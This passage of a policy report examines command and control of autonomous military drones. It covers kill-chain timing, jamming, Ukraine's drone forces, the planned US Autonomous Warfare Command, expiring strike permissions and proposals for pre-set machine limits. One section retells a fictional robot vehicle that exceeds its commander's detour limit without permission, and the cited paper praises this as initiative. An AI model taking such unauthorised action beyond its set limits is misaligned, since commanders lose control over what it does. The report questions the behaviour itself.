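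Suppose a radar finds an enemy missile launcher that will drive away in 20 minutes. An analyst takes six minutes to retype the report for the Navy, whose staff check it in four. The commander takes eight minutes to approve the strike, and the Navy's missile takes five to reach the target. The total is 23 minutes, so the launcher escapes. A direct link that eliminates the retyping cuts the total to 17 minutes, and the missile arrives in time. If the launcher were leaving in 15 minutes, the link alone would not be enough, and the commanders would also have to shorten the checks or the approval, or make some of those decisions in advance.

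A network can also supply missing data, such as the wider air picture that the isolated Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked in 2003. But faster links do not correct bad data, and they can spread errors, as communication between Patriot units did near Karbala.

A network also cannot settle conflicting claims to authority. In the launcher example, the ship's captain may want to save her missiles for an air attack, while the Army commander wants the launcher destroyed before it fires on his troops. They can disagree even when both see the same accurate map. Software that manages authorities can show them who has the final say and send that person the dispute in seconds, but it cannot decide who should have that authority. If two headquarters each believe they have it, better communications will reveal the conflict sooner without resolving it.

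People also need time to use the information they receive. Connecting more sensors would have given the Gettysburg's crew more to read in the minute or so before they fired. McGiffin expects AI to reduce this burden by processing data faster than any staff can, so that senior commanders need to delegate less. That could improve coordination, but it risks the over-centralisation that Simonetti and Tripodi warn about.

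### When an enemy jams the links

Jamming drowns out radio signals with noise. It usually weakens a network before it cuts it off completely, so messages arrive late or incomplete, or have to be rerouted. A force that spreads its battle network across different places needs at least three links: sensor to processor, processor to decider, and decider to effector. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of getting a message through in time, all three work about 73 per cent of the time. Giving each link an equally good and independent backup raises that to 97 per cent. Two radios on neighbouring frequencies would not be independent, because one jammer might block both.

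A slower link can also create a backlog. Suppose sensors send 100 updates a minute over a link that jamming has cut to 80. After ten minutes, 200 updates are waiting and a new one takes two and a half minutes to get through. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 20 nautical miles in that time. The display may look normal unless it shows how old each position is. Software can avoid the backlog by sending only the latest position of each aircraft. Orders are harder to discard, because a later order may assume that the unit received an earlier one.

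The Army's new network includes high-frequency radios and satellite links that resist jamming, and its computers are supposed to work with or without a connection to the cloud. According to GAO, testers reported after exercises in early 2026 that the transport layer was "resilient and effective", but that they had not stressed it to its full capacity. They postponed simulations of how the data layer performs when connections to the cloud are jammed or broken. The Army tested the network in combat-like conditions in the Mojave Desert that summer, but GAO's audit does not include the results. There is therefore little public evidence that the network would survive a serious attack.

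Units that lose their connection to the cloud need enough computing power of their own. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that secure computing was one of the department's biggest challenges and that the department wanted some of it in containers close to the fighting, Harper reports. Local computers would keep each unit's software running but would not keep the units' information the same. If two units with identical information lose contact at noon, each then adds only what its own sensors detect, and by half past twelve their software may recommend different plans for the same battle.

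Orders can diverge in the same way. Suppose a joint commander moves a safe route for returning drones at 14.10, and the new order reaches the Air Force but not an Army air defence battery whose link is down. At 14.20 the drones correctly fly the new route. The battery, also following the last valid order it received, sees unidentified aircraft where it expects none.

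## Separate commands for uncrewed forces: Ukraine and the United States

A shared network does not determine who commands the machines connected to it. Ukraine and the United States have both tried to settle this by giving uncrewed forces their own command. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a branch of the military in 2024 and has used them in combat since. The United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) on 30 September 2026 and wants it to begin work by 1 October 2027. Ukraine's wartime experience has more to do with coordination between people than with machine speed, because pilots steer most Ukrainian drones by radio or through a fibre-optic cable.

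### Ukraine's drone branch and its brigades

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of the new branch in February 2024. Its first commander was Vadym Sukharevskyi, an army colonel. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader who had built up one of the country's best-known drone units, replaced him in June 2025.

The branch develops tactics, trains crews and has its own brigades and regiments for reconnaissance and strikes, but it does not control every military drone in Ukraine. Ordinary combat brigades keep drone companies or battalions, which take orders from the brigade commander. Some of the branch's best units began this way, including K-2 in the 54th Mechanised Brigade and Achilles in the 92nd Assault Brigade. In early 2025 the defence ministry began a project called the Drone Line to expand these two units and three others. Its aim was to create a strip 10 to 15 kilometres deep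 in which Russian troops could not move without drones finding and hitting them.

One stretch of front can therefore have two sets of drone crews. The brigade's own crews know the ground and the infantry they protect, and their commander can redirect them with a phone call. Crews from the separate branch are more specialised, and the high command can move them to wherever the fighting is worst. But they report both to their own branch and to the ground commander responsible for the sector. The brigade also cannot build its defence around a unit that may leave next week.

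The BBC reported in 2025 that Brovdi's forces made up about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military but accounted for about a third of the targets it destroyed. That is about 16 times the military's average per person, but the average includes cooks, drivers and clerks, so the brigades' own drone crews would be a fairer comparison. K-2 and Achilles had also made their reputations before they joined the branch, so its results partly reflect which units it took in. The figures are good evidence that Ukraine has some excellent drone units, but not that moving them into a separate branch made them better.

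### Delta and the flight plan

Both sets of crews can use Delta, software that puts friendly and enemy positions on one map. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka developed it, and the defence ministry later took it over. Users add sightings from drones, satellites, sensors and people on the ground. Another part of the system carries live drone video, which units had previously shared through commercial services such as Google Meet and Discord. In August 2025 the ministry announced that it had extended Delta to all the defence forces.

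*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (2024), Kateryna Bondar's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares Delta with the Pentagon's attempt to link its armed services. Ukraine had some advantages in building such a system. It was fighting one enemy on its own territory, had less old equipment to connect, and let the system run on cloud servers abroad. The Pentagon has to serve forces all over the world and protect secrets that it shares with only some allies.

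Mission Control is a module for planning and coordinating drone flights. In principle, a crew enters what it is flying, from where, over which area and when. A neighbouring brigade can then see that the drone is friendly, and a jamming team can avoid jamming its frequency or ask the crew to wait. Sharing the plan slows the crew only slightly, because it does not need permission from a distant headquarters for every turn.

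The method depends on crews entering their flights and on other units checking them. An infantryman who hears a drone 300 metres away, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, has about 11 seconds before it reaches him, so he is unlikely to check a tablet before trying to shoot it down or jam it. Delta can give his headquarters the right information and still be too slow for him. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers who could not tell whose drones were overhead sometimes tried to shoot down or jam all of them.

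### Jammed by their own side

Troops use jammers to cut the link between an enemy drone and its pilot. If their own drones use the same frequencies, the jammers will disable those as well. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a study by Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Russia, too, disrupted its own forces with jamming in the first months of the invasion.

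Friendly drones can also interfere with each other. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian team flying small attack drones, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that as many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies in busy parts of the front. The teams had procedures for taking turns, but these did not always work. If two drones flew on the same channel, they usually disrupted each other's signals and at least one crashed. Even when the procedures worked, a team sometimes waited half an hour to take off.

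Simple arithmetic gives a wait of that length. If 12 teams share four channels and each flight lasts 15 minutes, the first four teams start immediately, the next four after 15 minutes, and the last four after 30. A target such as a truck has probably gone by then. Adding drone teams would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of drones in the air.

Jajcay's team hit the intended target on 43 per cent of its sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when it included missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or interference. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025), another RUSI study, Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Neither estimate separates the effect of friendly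 jamming from that of Russian jamming, bad weather and broken parts, so the size of this well-documented problem is unknown.

A separate drone branch can buy radios that use more frequencies and teach crews to share those frequencies. But many of the jammers belong to infantry battalions and other units outside the branch, and Brovdi cannot order an infantry captain to switch one off. Someone with authority over the whole sector has to decide which frequencies stay clear and when protecting the infantry matters more than a strike. In Ukraine, that is the ground commander's job, whichever branch the drones come from.

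### How much the drones decide for themselves

Ukraine used little autonomy in its first years of mass drone warfare. Bondar's later study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), found that about 10,000 of the almost two million drones the military bought in 2024, or about half a per cent, had AI features. The most useful feature was guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the link. Bondar reported that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The numbers have presumably grown since.

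Some units have gone further. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing and order of their strikes. Three people could run an operation that would otherwise have needed nine. The drones operated autonomously in combat, but in far smaller groups than the swarms DARPA tested in a mock town.

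A drone with this kind of guidance no longer needs its pilot once it has locked on. This makes it much less vulnerable to a neighbouring unit's jammer, but it also means that the pilot may be unable to call it off. If it locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it reaches the target in 18 seconds. A pilot who realises after five seconds that the vehicle is Ukrainian still has time to abort if the link works and the software accepts the command. If friendly jamming has cut the link, the drone is, in terms of C2 integrity, acting on a valid order that nobody can withdraw.

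### A twelfth American command

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, cited Ukraine when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) at Quantico. He argued that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). AutoWarCom would be the military's 12th combatant command, and its commander would hold four-star rank, the highest in normal use (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

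AutoWarCom would also be unusual in having what Hegseth called "service-like authorities". As well as employing forces, it would do some of the services' work of building them. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, a critical article in The Intercept (Turse, 2026), reports that Hegseth promised it powers over personnel, budgets and buying, and dedicated careers for officers and enlisted troops.

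A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. Its leaders are Owen West, a Marine veteran, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed boats and aircraft. West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that acquired technology for the Replicator boat tests. Both men report directly to Hegseth.

In an open letter in October, they proposed moving buying decisions and money to front-line units. They would judge success by how quickly a problem in the field gets a solution that can be produced at scale, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). A battalion whose drones keep losing their signal could then pay an engineer to fix the radio instead of sending a request to Washington. But the fix may put its drones on the frequency that the next battalion uses, and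 it would still count as a success unless someone also recorded the effect on neighbouring units.

On 30 November, West and Strasiser set deadlines for Project Agincourt in a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The project was to send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress about the new powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach "initial operational capability", when it can begin some of its work, on 1 October 2027.

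The memo also gives AutoWarCom's approved mission, which is mostly to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The command must also "deliver persistent combat power", which could mean commanding drones in battle or supplying them to others who do. The two would require very different headquarters, since only one that directs strikes must operate around the clock.

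### Congress and the money

Before Hegseth's plan, the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 version of the annual defence policy bill included a command for robot warfare under a four-star general, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth's plan also needs legislation. On 8 December the House and Senate both released new versions of the bill, with differences still to resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

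Congress may address part of the problem that the new four-star command is meant to solve whether or not it creates the command, because common standards do not require a new headquarters. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains sections on a framework to make certain small drones work together, standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones, and autonomy requirements for crewless boats.

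Under the November memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This could probably do part of what legislation would, for instance by giving West's team buying powers that other Pentagon offices already hold. But he cannot delegate a power he lacks, and a later secretary could cancel an arrangement based on a memo more easily than one set in law.

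Funding is even less certain. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. Even if the bill passes, it would be an awkward way to fund a permanent organisation, which has to keep paying for batteries, repairs and instructors after it has bought its drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones, among other things, depends on steady yearly increases and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

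### Who may stop the drone

Suppose an army brigade is defending a town inside a joint commander's area. AutoWarCom sends a company to help, with 40 attack drones that can search for vehicles by themselves. American doctrine has several ways to connect the company to the brigade. Under tactical control, the brigade commander directs what the company does during the mission, while the company's parent organisation still looks after its people and equipment. Under a support relationship, the company helps the brigade but stays under its own commander. The Pentagon has not publicly said which relationship it intends for AutoWarCom, and who has authority over the company depends on that choice.

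| | Brigade has tactical control | AutoWarCom keeps control and supports the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the drone unit its orders | The brigade commander | The unit's own commander, in response to the brigade's requests |
| Who sets its software limits | AutoWarCom sets the basic limits, and the joint commander and brigade add their own | AutoWarCom sets them, including any that the joint commander and brigade ask for |
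| Who can stop it | The brigade can order the operator to stop | The brigade has to ask, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise |

One of the brigade's ambulances might take a wrong turn into the area the drones are searching. If the brigade has tactical control of the drones, its operations officer calls the drone operator, which takes perhaps 20 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 550 metres. Under a support relationship, the officer might call a liaison officer, who calls the drone company's headquarters, which calls the operator. At 20 seconds each, the three calls take a minute, and the drone covers almost 1.7 kilometres. A direct emergency channel would remove the difference, but the two organisations would have to agree in advance that a brigade officer may use it and that the operator must obey.

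The support relationship is worse if the two commanders disagree, because the joint commander works for the regional combatant command and the drone company works for AutoWarCom. Their lowest common superior is the secretary of defence. Nobody would take a dispute over an ambulance to him, so the order that sends the drones has to settle such disputes beforehand. American doctrine normally lets a supported commander choose the priority and timing of targets, which helps but does not by itself enable the commander to halt another command's drone in flight.

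Software limits are a separate difficulty because several levels of command have good reasons to set them. AutoWarCom's engineers know when target recognition becomes unreliable, so they might forbid attacks in fog. The joint commander knows where the hospitals are, and the brigade knows which road its ambulances use today. A sensible rule would let each lower level tighten the limits but not loosen them. But if only AutoWarCom's technicians can enter a new restriction, and they take two hours, the software will still allow attacks on the ambulance road for two hours after the brigade forbids them.

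Existing policy does not allocate these powers between commands. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It does not specify whether the brigade commander or the drone company's commander exercises that judgement. A presidential memorandum on AI, discussed in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, goes somewhat further by assigning accountability at every level of command and requiring controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system. In the ambulance case, the drone operator has that ability, but the brigade is the one that knows something is wrong.

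### Two older answers: special operations and cyber

The United States already has two combatant commands with some of a service's functions, and they divide authority in opposite ways.

Congress passed a law in 1986 creating US Special Operations Command, after the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran. The command has its own budget, trains its forces and buys equipment that only special operations forces need, while the services supply people and standard equipment. For example, a special operations helicopter may be an Army aircraft with extra fuel tanks and sensors that the command has paid for. When its troops go to a region, the regional combatant commander by law commands their missions unless the President or the secretary of defence directs otherwise, so Special Operations Command usually does not direct the forces it has prepared once they are in the field.

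US Cyber Command, which became a full combatant command in 2018, keeps more control itself. It has gained powers over budgets and buying, while the services provide its people. Many of the teams that support regional commanders remain under Cyber Command, so a regional commander who wants to disable an enemy's computer network has to ask, as an Air Force battle manager would.

Cyber Command does this because its weapons may work only once, since a target that discovers a break-in can fix the vulnerability, and because an operation against a server in one region can affect computers in another. Attack drones over a town are more like artillery, in that their effects are local and the people most at risk from a mistake are nearby. That is a reason to use the special operations model, in which AutoWarCom would prepare drone units and then hand them to the regional commander, who could put them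 under a brigade. Drones that fly 2,000 kilometres across the borders of two regional commands may be an exception.

Neither model fits AutoWarCom neatly. Special operations forces are fairly small and distinct, so it is usually clear which equipment is peculiar to them, but nearly every part of a modern military will use drones. If a destroyer carries ten drones, AutoWarCom could claim the authority to buy them because they are autonomous, and the Navy could claim it because they fit in the ship's hangar and use its radios. The Cyber Command model raises a different problem, with recruitment and training. Erica Lonergan and Mark Montgomery argued in *United States Cyber Force* (2024), a report for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, that the services recruit and train cyber personnel so inconsistently that the country needs a separate cyber service. AutoWarCom could face similar inconsistency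 if four or five services each design their own drone career.

### What a separate command could improve

The best argument for a separate command is that it could enforce common standards. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes Operation Jailbreak, in which the Army asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate. If an army has to ask for this after buying the equipment, someone should have required compatible connections earlier. A command that controls much of the money could refuse to pay for drones without them. It would then have more influence than the joint team coordinating CJADC2, which could write designs but had no authority over the obstacles GAO identified.

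A specialised command could also learn faster. If one of five services discovers that a new jammer blocks its drones, the other four may keep losing aircraft for weeks while each rediscovers the problem and commissions its own fix. A single command could distribute one fix to all five. Any mistake in that fix would also reach all five, so someone would first need to test it with the infantry's jammers and the air defence crews' radars. Testing would add some delay, but much less than developing five separate fixes.

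Expertise takes longer to build, which gives a command with its own career fields an advantage. The Patriot crews of 2003 had inexperienced operators, and soldiers still moved on before they mastered the job. A drone specialist who stays in the field for 15 years can learn to notice when the software is behaving oddly. But part of this does not require a joint command. The Army already had a job for drone specialists, 15X, which it described as its newest role in August 2026, before Hegseth's speech.

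### One more boundary

On 1 October, the day after the speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Demarest (2026) reports in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that his memo also appointed an executive to buy autonomous equipment and told the Army to work out how to use it in at least six kinds of formation, including armour and aviation. Telle presented the order as following Hegseth's lead. An Army drone company could soon have to deal with its brigade, FASCOM and AutoWarCom.

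This could work if the three do different things. FASCOM might adapt drones for tank units while AutoWarCom sets the message formats that every service follows. But both have a mandate to buy autonomous systems quickly, so they could easily order different radios. *Army's new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* (Myers, 2026) describes the Army's command as a way to speed up purchases, and *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that AutoWarCom is meant to fix a buying system that cannot keep up with technology.

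A new US command for uncrewed forces would also add coordination work, because each service would have to agree on frequencies and safe routes with it as well as with the other services. It may save more coordination than it adds if it replaces the services' separate drone offices, but the Army has just enlarged its own office. Ukraine's separate branch is strong but has not fully solved the problem, since brigades kept their drones and sector commanders still have to coordinate them with every unit's jammers.

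Critics quoted by Turse worry more about money and oversight. An anonymous former Pentagon official expects "a fiasco financially", and Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense thinks the command is meant to avoid the oversight autonomous weapons need. Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible. Ukraine has done this out of necessity and gained a great deal from it, because no test range reproduces Russian jamming. But an untested weapon is more dangerous to a joint force when nearby units have never trained with it and do not know how it behaves after losing its link.

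The emphasis on buying is understandable, since the United States has fewer cheap drones than it wants and needs to have them before it can coordinate them. Vincent lists four milestones from the November memo: guidance to the force, career fields, talks with Congress and a nominee. Unless the guidance covers this, none of the milestones requires anyone to decide who will command AutoWarCom's drones once they enter another commander's area.

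## Giving machines their limits in advance

Even when everyone agrees on who commands a drone, that commander may be unable to reach it in time. Several proposals therefore have her make her decisions before launch, when she and her staff have hours or weeks to think instead of seconds, and send the drone out with its limits already set. The Pentagon has had a general rule of this kind since 2012, but the more detailed schemes exist only on paper.

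### A patrol order and an eight-minute gap

In a hypothetical case, a joint commander sends Army and Navy drones to protect a harbour from small crewless boats carrying explosives. Her order sets five limits.

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Area | 20 kilometres of coast, out to 10 kilometres from shore; Army drones take the inner half and Navy drones the outer half |
| Time window | 60 minutes from launch |
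| Permitted targets | Small boats moving faster than 25 knots with nobody visible aboard |
| Stop conditions | Hold fire on detecting a person aboard or a friendly transponder |
| Lost contact | Carry on for 15 minutes, then lock weapons and fly to a holding area |

Just after minute 10, jamming cuts the Navy drones' link. At minute 12 the commander learns that friendly commandos are leaving the beach earlier than planned, in two fast boats. The commandos are lying flat under a dark cover, and their transponders are off. She orders every drone to hold fire on boats. The Army's drones receive the order at once, but the Navy's don't receive it until minute 20.

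The Army drones stop attacking and follow the boats with their cameras. If a real explosive boat comes through, they will let it pass too, a risk the commander has accepted. The Navy drones continue under the old order. If each replans every ten seconds, it makes 48 decisions in those eight minutes based on a permission the commander has withdrawn.

At 30 knots, the commandos take a little over five minutes to cross the Army's half and reach the Navy's at about minute 17. For the next two and a half minutes, a Navy drone may attack them unless its camera detects a person under the cover. Such an attack would comply with every limit the drone had been given but still fail the test of C2 integrity.

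### Letting the permission expire

A commander could grant permission to attack that expires unless she keeps renewing it. For example, her headquarters could send a renewal every minute, each valid for five minutes. Computer engineers use a similar arrangement, called a lease, when one machine gives another temporary control of a file and might lose contact with it.

The Navy drones receive their last renewal at minute 10, so their permission ends at minute 15, about two minutes before the commandos arrive.

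| Minute | Army drones | Navy drones, no expiry | Navy drones, five-minute expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | May attack | May attack | May attack; last renewal arrives |
| 12 | Receive the change and hold fire | May attack | May attack |
| 15 | Hold fire | May attack | Permission ends; keep searching but hold fire |
| 17 | Hold fire | May attack the commandos | Hold fire as the commandos pass |
| 20 | Hold fire | Receive the change and hold fire | Receive the change and hold fire |

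The expiry cuts the time the Navy drones spend acting on a withdrawn permission from eight minutes to three. The commander also knows that from minute 15 they should be holding fire, even though she has not heard from them. A ten-minute permission would have lasted until minute 20, too late to help. A two-minute permission would have ended at minute 12, but then any break in the link longer than two minutes would disarm the drones.

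The expiry can hurt the mission. If the commandos had stayed ashore and the order had not changed, the Navy drones would still have held fire from minute 15 to minute 20. An explosive boat doing 30 knots would cover about 4.6 kilometres in that time, nearly the whole outer half, and only the Army's drones would be left to stop it. An enemy who learned about the expiry could jam the link for five minutes and then send in the boats.

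Shortening the lost-contact rule from 15 minutes to five would have had the same effect here, but it would not help if the delay were somewhere else. For example, the commander's change might sit unread at Navy headquarters while the Navy's control station stayed in contact with its drones, so the lost-contact timer would never start. An expiry would still work if the renewals came from the joint commander and named the current order. If the Navy's station produced its own renewals, it would keep renewing an order she had dropped.

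If both services relied on one headquarters for renewals, losing it would disarm their drones within minutes. A deputy headquarters could take over the renewals. Computers would have to send them, because a staff with 20 such orders in force would otherwise have to approve 1,200 renewals an hour and would soon approve them without looking. Only permissions should expire, because if a ban on attacking a hospital ran out after five minutes, a lost link would make the drone more dangerous.

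### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets general rules that an order like this one must follow. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." Such a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from its operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. The directive contains no figures, so the commander chooses the 60 minutes and the 20 kilometres.

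The rule would not have saved the commandos. At minute 18 the Navy drones are still within their permitted area and hour. Their software holds the commander's intentions from before the launch and has no indication that she now intends something else.

The directive is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets if it loses contact. If the harbour drones had been semi-autonomous, the jamming at minute 10 would have protected the commandos, but it would also have ended the defence of the outer half.

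Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They review the design and its testing but not each patrol order, so they could still miss a badly chosen 15-minute rule.

The current text of the Defense Department's autonomous weapons directive took effect on 25 January 2023 (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). In June 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, and in late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

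A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was more continuity than change and that it made sense to revise the policy as the technology changed.

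CSIS wants the update to cover command software as well as drones. In the harbour case, if joint software assigned boats to both services' drones, it would be choosing the targets, so the limits on time and area would have to apply to it. This extension makes sense for a joint force because such software might be the only place where anyone could stop both services' drones at once.

### Advance control directives

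Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes an advance control directive, in which a commander sets out what an autonomous system may do during a period when people cannot intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can use an advance care directive to set out which treatments she would accept if she later became unable to decide.

Most of the work goes into planning. The commander, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators work together to run the system through many situations at a pace people can follow. They slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds so they can examine each decision. They speed up a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks, because people stop paying attention when nothing happens for a long time. The commander then signs a directive based on what the team has learned.

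Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, which each country would adapt:

- a general description of the system, including its sensors and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out and their limits
- its legal obligations and other rules
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which behaviour, including the manufacturer's share
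- safety procedures
- how to recover a damaged machine
- what it must record for later review

Once deployed, the machine compares what it senses with the situations in the directive, records any differences and chooses among the actions the commander approved. When contact resumes, it sends the commander its records. The first directive for a new weapon might take a lot of work, but Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of directives that they can update.

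For the harbour patrol, the directive would exist before anyone wrote the order. The planning team might have simulated friendly boats without transponders, learned how often the drones mistook them for targets, and then shortened the 15-minute rule. But the medical comparison fails in an important way because the joint commander, unlike a patient whose directive has taken over, can still decide at minute 12. Her difficulty is getting the decision to the drones. Devitt's list has no separate entry for withdrawing a directive or letting it expire, and a joint force would need one.

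Devitt warns that medical directives have a discouraging record. They have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but a good deal of evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and doctors and patients find it very hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She answers that machines are easier to limit than people, because a commander can authorise a small set of functions and the machine will not alter that set. She gives rescue robots in a collapsed mine as one of the less controversial uses.

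Her chapter is a proposal, and she reports no trial of it. She argues that a justified weapon should have such a directive, but not that any particular weapon is justified.

### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University describe the first version of their model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm). Three groups share oversight in this version. System architects build the basic logic. Operational commanders set the mission's limits and ethical boundaries. Field supervisors stay in contact during the operation and can override or halt the system.

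In the harbour example, the architects would decide how the software recognises a person aboard a boat, and the joint commander would set the area and the permitted targets. An Army supervisor could see at minute 12 that his drones had stopped. The Navy's supervisor would have nothing to do until minute 20, because his job depends on the failed link.

This version of SYNTHComm also requires a person to evaluate and approve each target and attack. Annett and Giordano concede that this takes time, but argue that people use the time to make judgements about proportionality and the risk to civilians that no algorithm can make. Their argument is reasonable when there are minutes to spare, but weaker against a missile or a fast boat, when waiting also puts lives at risk.

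*Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026) proposes building the commander's intent into the software from the start, as constraints and weightings. It calls the usual answer, human approval of each lethal action, "as obvious as it is wrong", because by the time someone sees the final request, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving that person few real choices.

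Annett and Giordano treat a system's behaviour, A(f), as a spectrum of frequencies, with slow components, such as the purpose of the mission, and fast ones, such as a swerve to follow a boat. A weighting function, W(f), turns some components up and others down, as an equaliser does with bass and treble. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), the behaviour the system actually shows. Their diagram, however, labels S(f) as the supervisor's constraints, so the notation is inconsistent. They also do not explain how an engineer would measure the frequency of a commander's intent.

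The difference between a weighting and a constraint matters in practice. Suppose the drone's software counts a destroyed enemy boat as worth 1 and a destroyed friendly boat as a loss of 10. If p is the chance that the boat is hostile, attacking is worth more than holding fire when

p − 10(1 − p) > 0, or p > 10/11, about 91 per cent.

If a drone calculates a 95 per cent probability that the commandos are hostile, it will attack. Raising the loss for a mistaken attack to 100 lifts the threshold to about 99 per cent, so the drone would not attack them. A constraint against attacking any boat would protect them whatever probability the software calculated, but it would also let every enemy boat through. Weightings leave more room to adapt, so they suit choices of route or search pattern. A constraint is a safer way to prevent the few mistakes that a commander will never accept.

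The two say their group is now applying fuzzy logic, which represents degrees between yes and no, so that control can shift gradually between people and machines. They have not reported a test of SYNTHComm.

### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase in a second sense, to mean mission command applied to machines. The commander gives a robot a purpose, a desired end and some limits, and the robot works out how to achieve that end within those limits. It may also divide the mission and pass parts to other machines. Programmers would first need to encode orders, constraints and intent in a form software can act on. Hepworth and colleagues suggest building on existing work such as Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for describing roles, goals and limits to both people and machines.

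A fictional story illustrates the idea. A robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery, and offers the commander three routes that trade speed against the risk of detection. He picks the middle one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks for a report and recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back to him and leaves. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. When the vehicle's request does not get through, it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

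Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good initiative. For an ambulance it probably is, since waiting by the tree could kill the patient and the detour takes only a few minutes. The same behaviour would be dangerous in the harbour, where a Navy drone that relaxed its limits for the wider purpose of protecting the harbour might leave its area to chase a boat and fly into the path of somebody else's aircraft. The commander therefore has to specify which limits a machine may exceed when it cannot request permission, and by how much. She might let the drone fly 2 kilometres outside its area to avoid a storm, but never to attack.

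Based on the story, the paper revises analyst Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command suit machines. Bunker gave intent, orders and initiative a mixed verdict, while the paper judges all three suitable, provided initiative is kept within bounds. It still judges mutual trust unsuitable, because a machine cannot trust its commander. The story can show what the idea means, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle would interpret the order correctly, because its writers decided that the fictional one would.

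For joint forces, the most important part of Hepworth and colleagues' paper is its list of unfinished work. They say that unity of command still needs basic definitions and measures before anyone can apply it to teams of people and robots, and that there is hardly any research on unity of effort in such teams. The robot in their example has one commander and no neighbouring unit from another service.

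### Surprises and the meaning of an order

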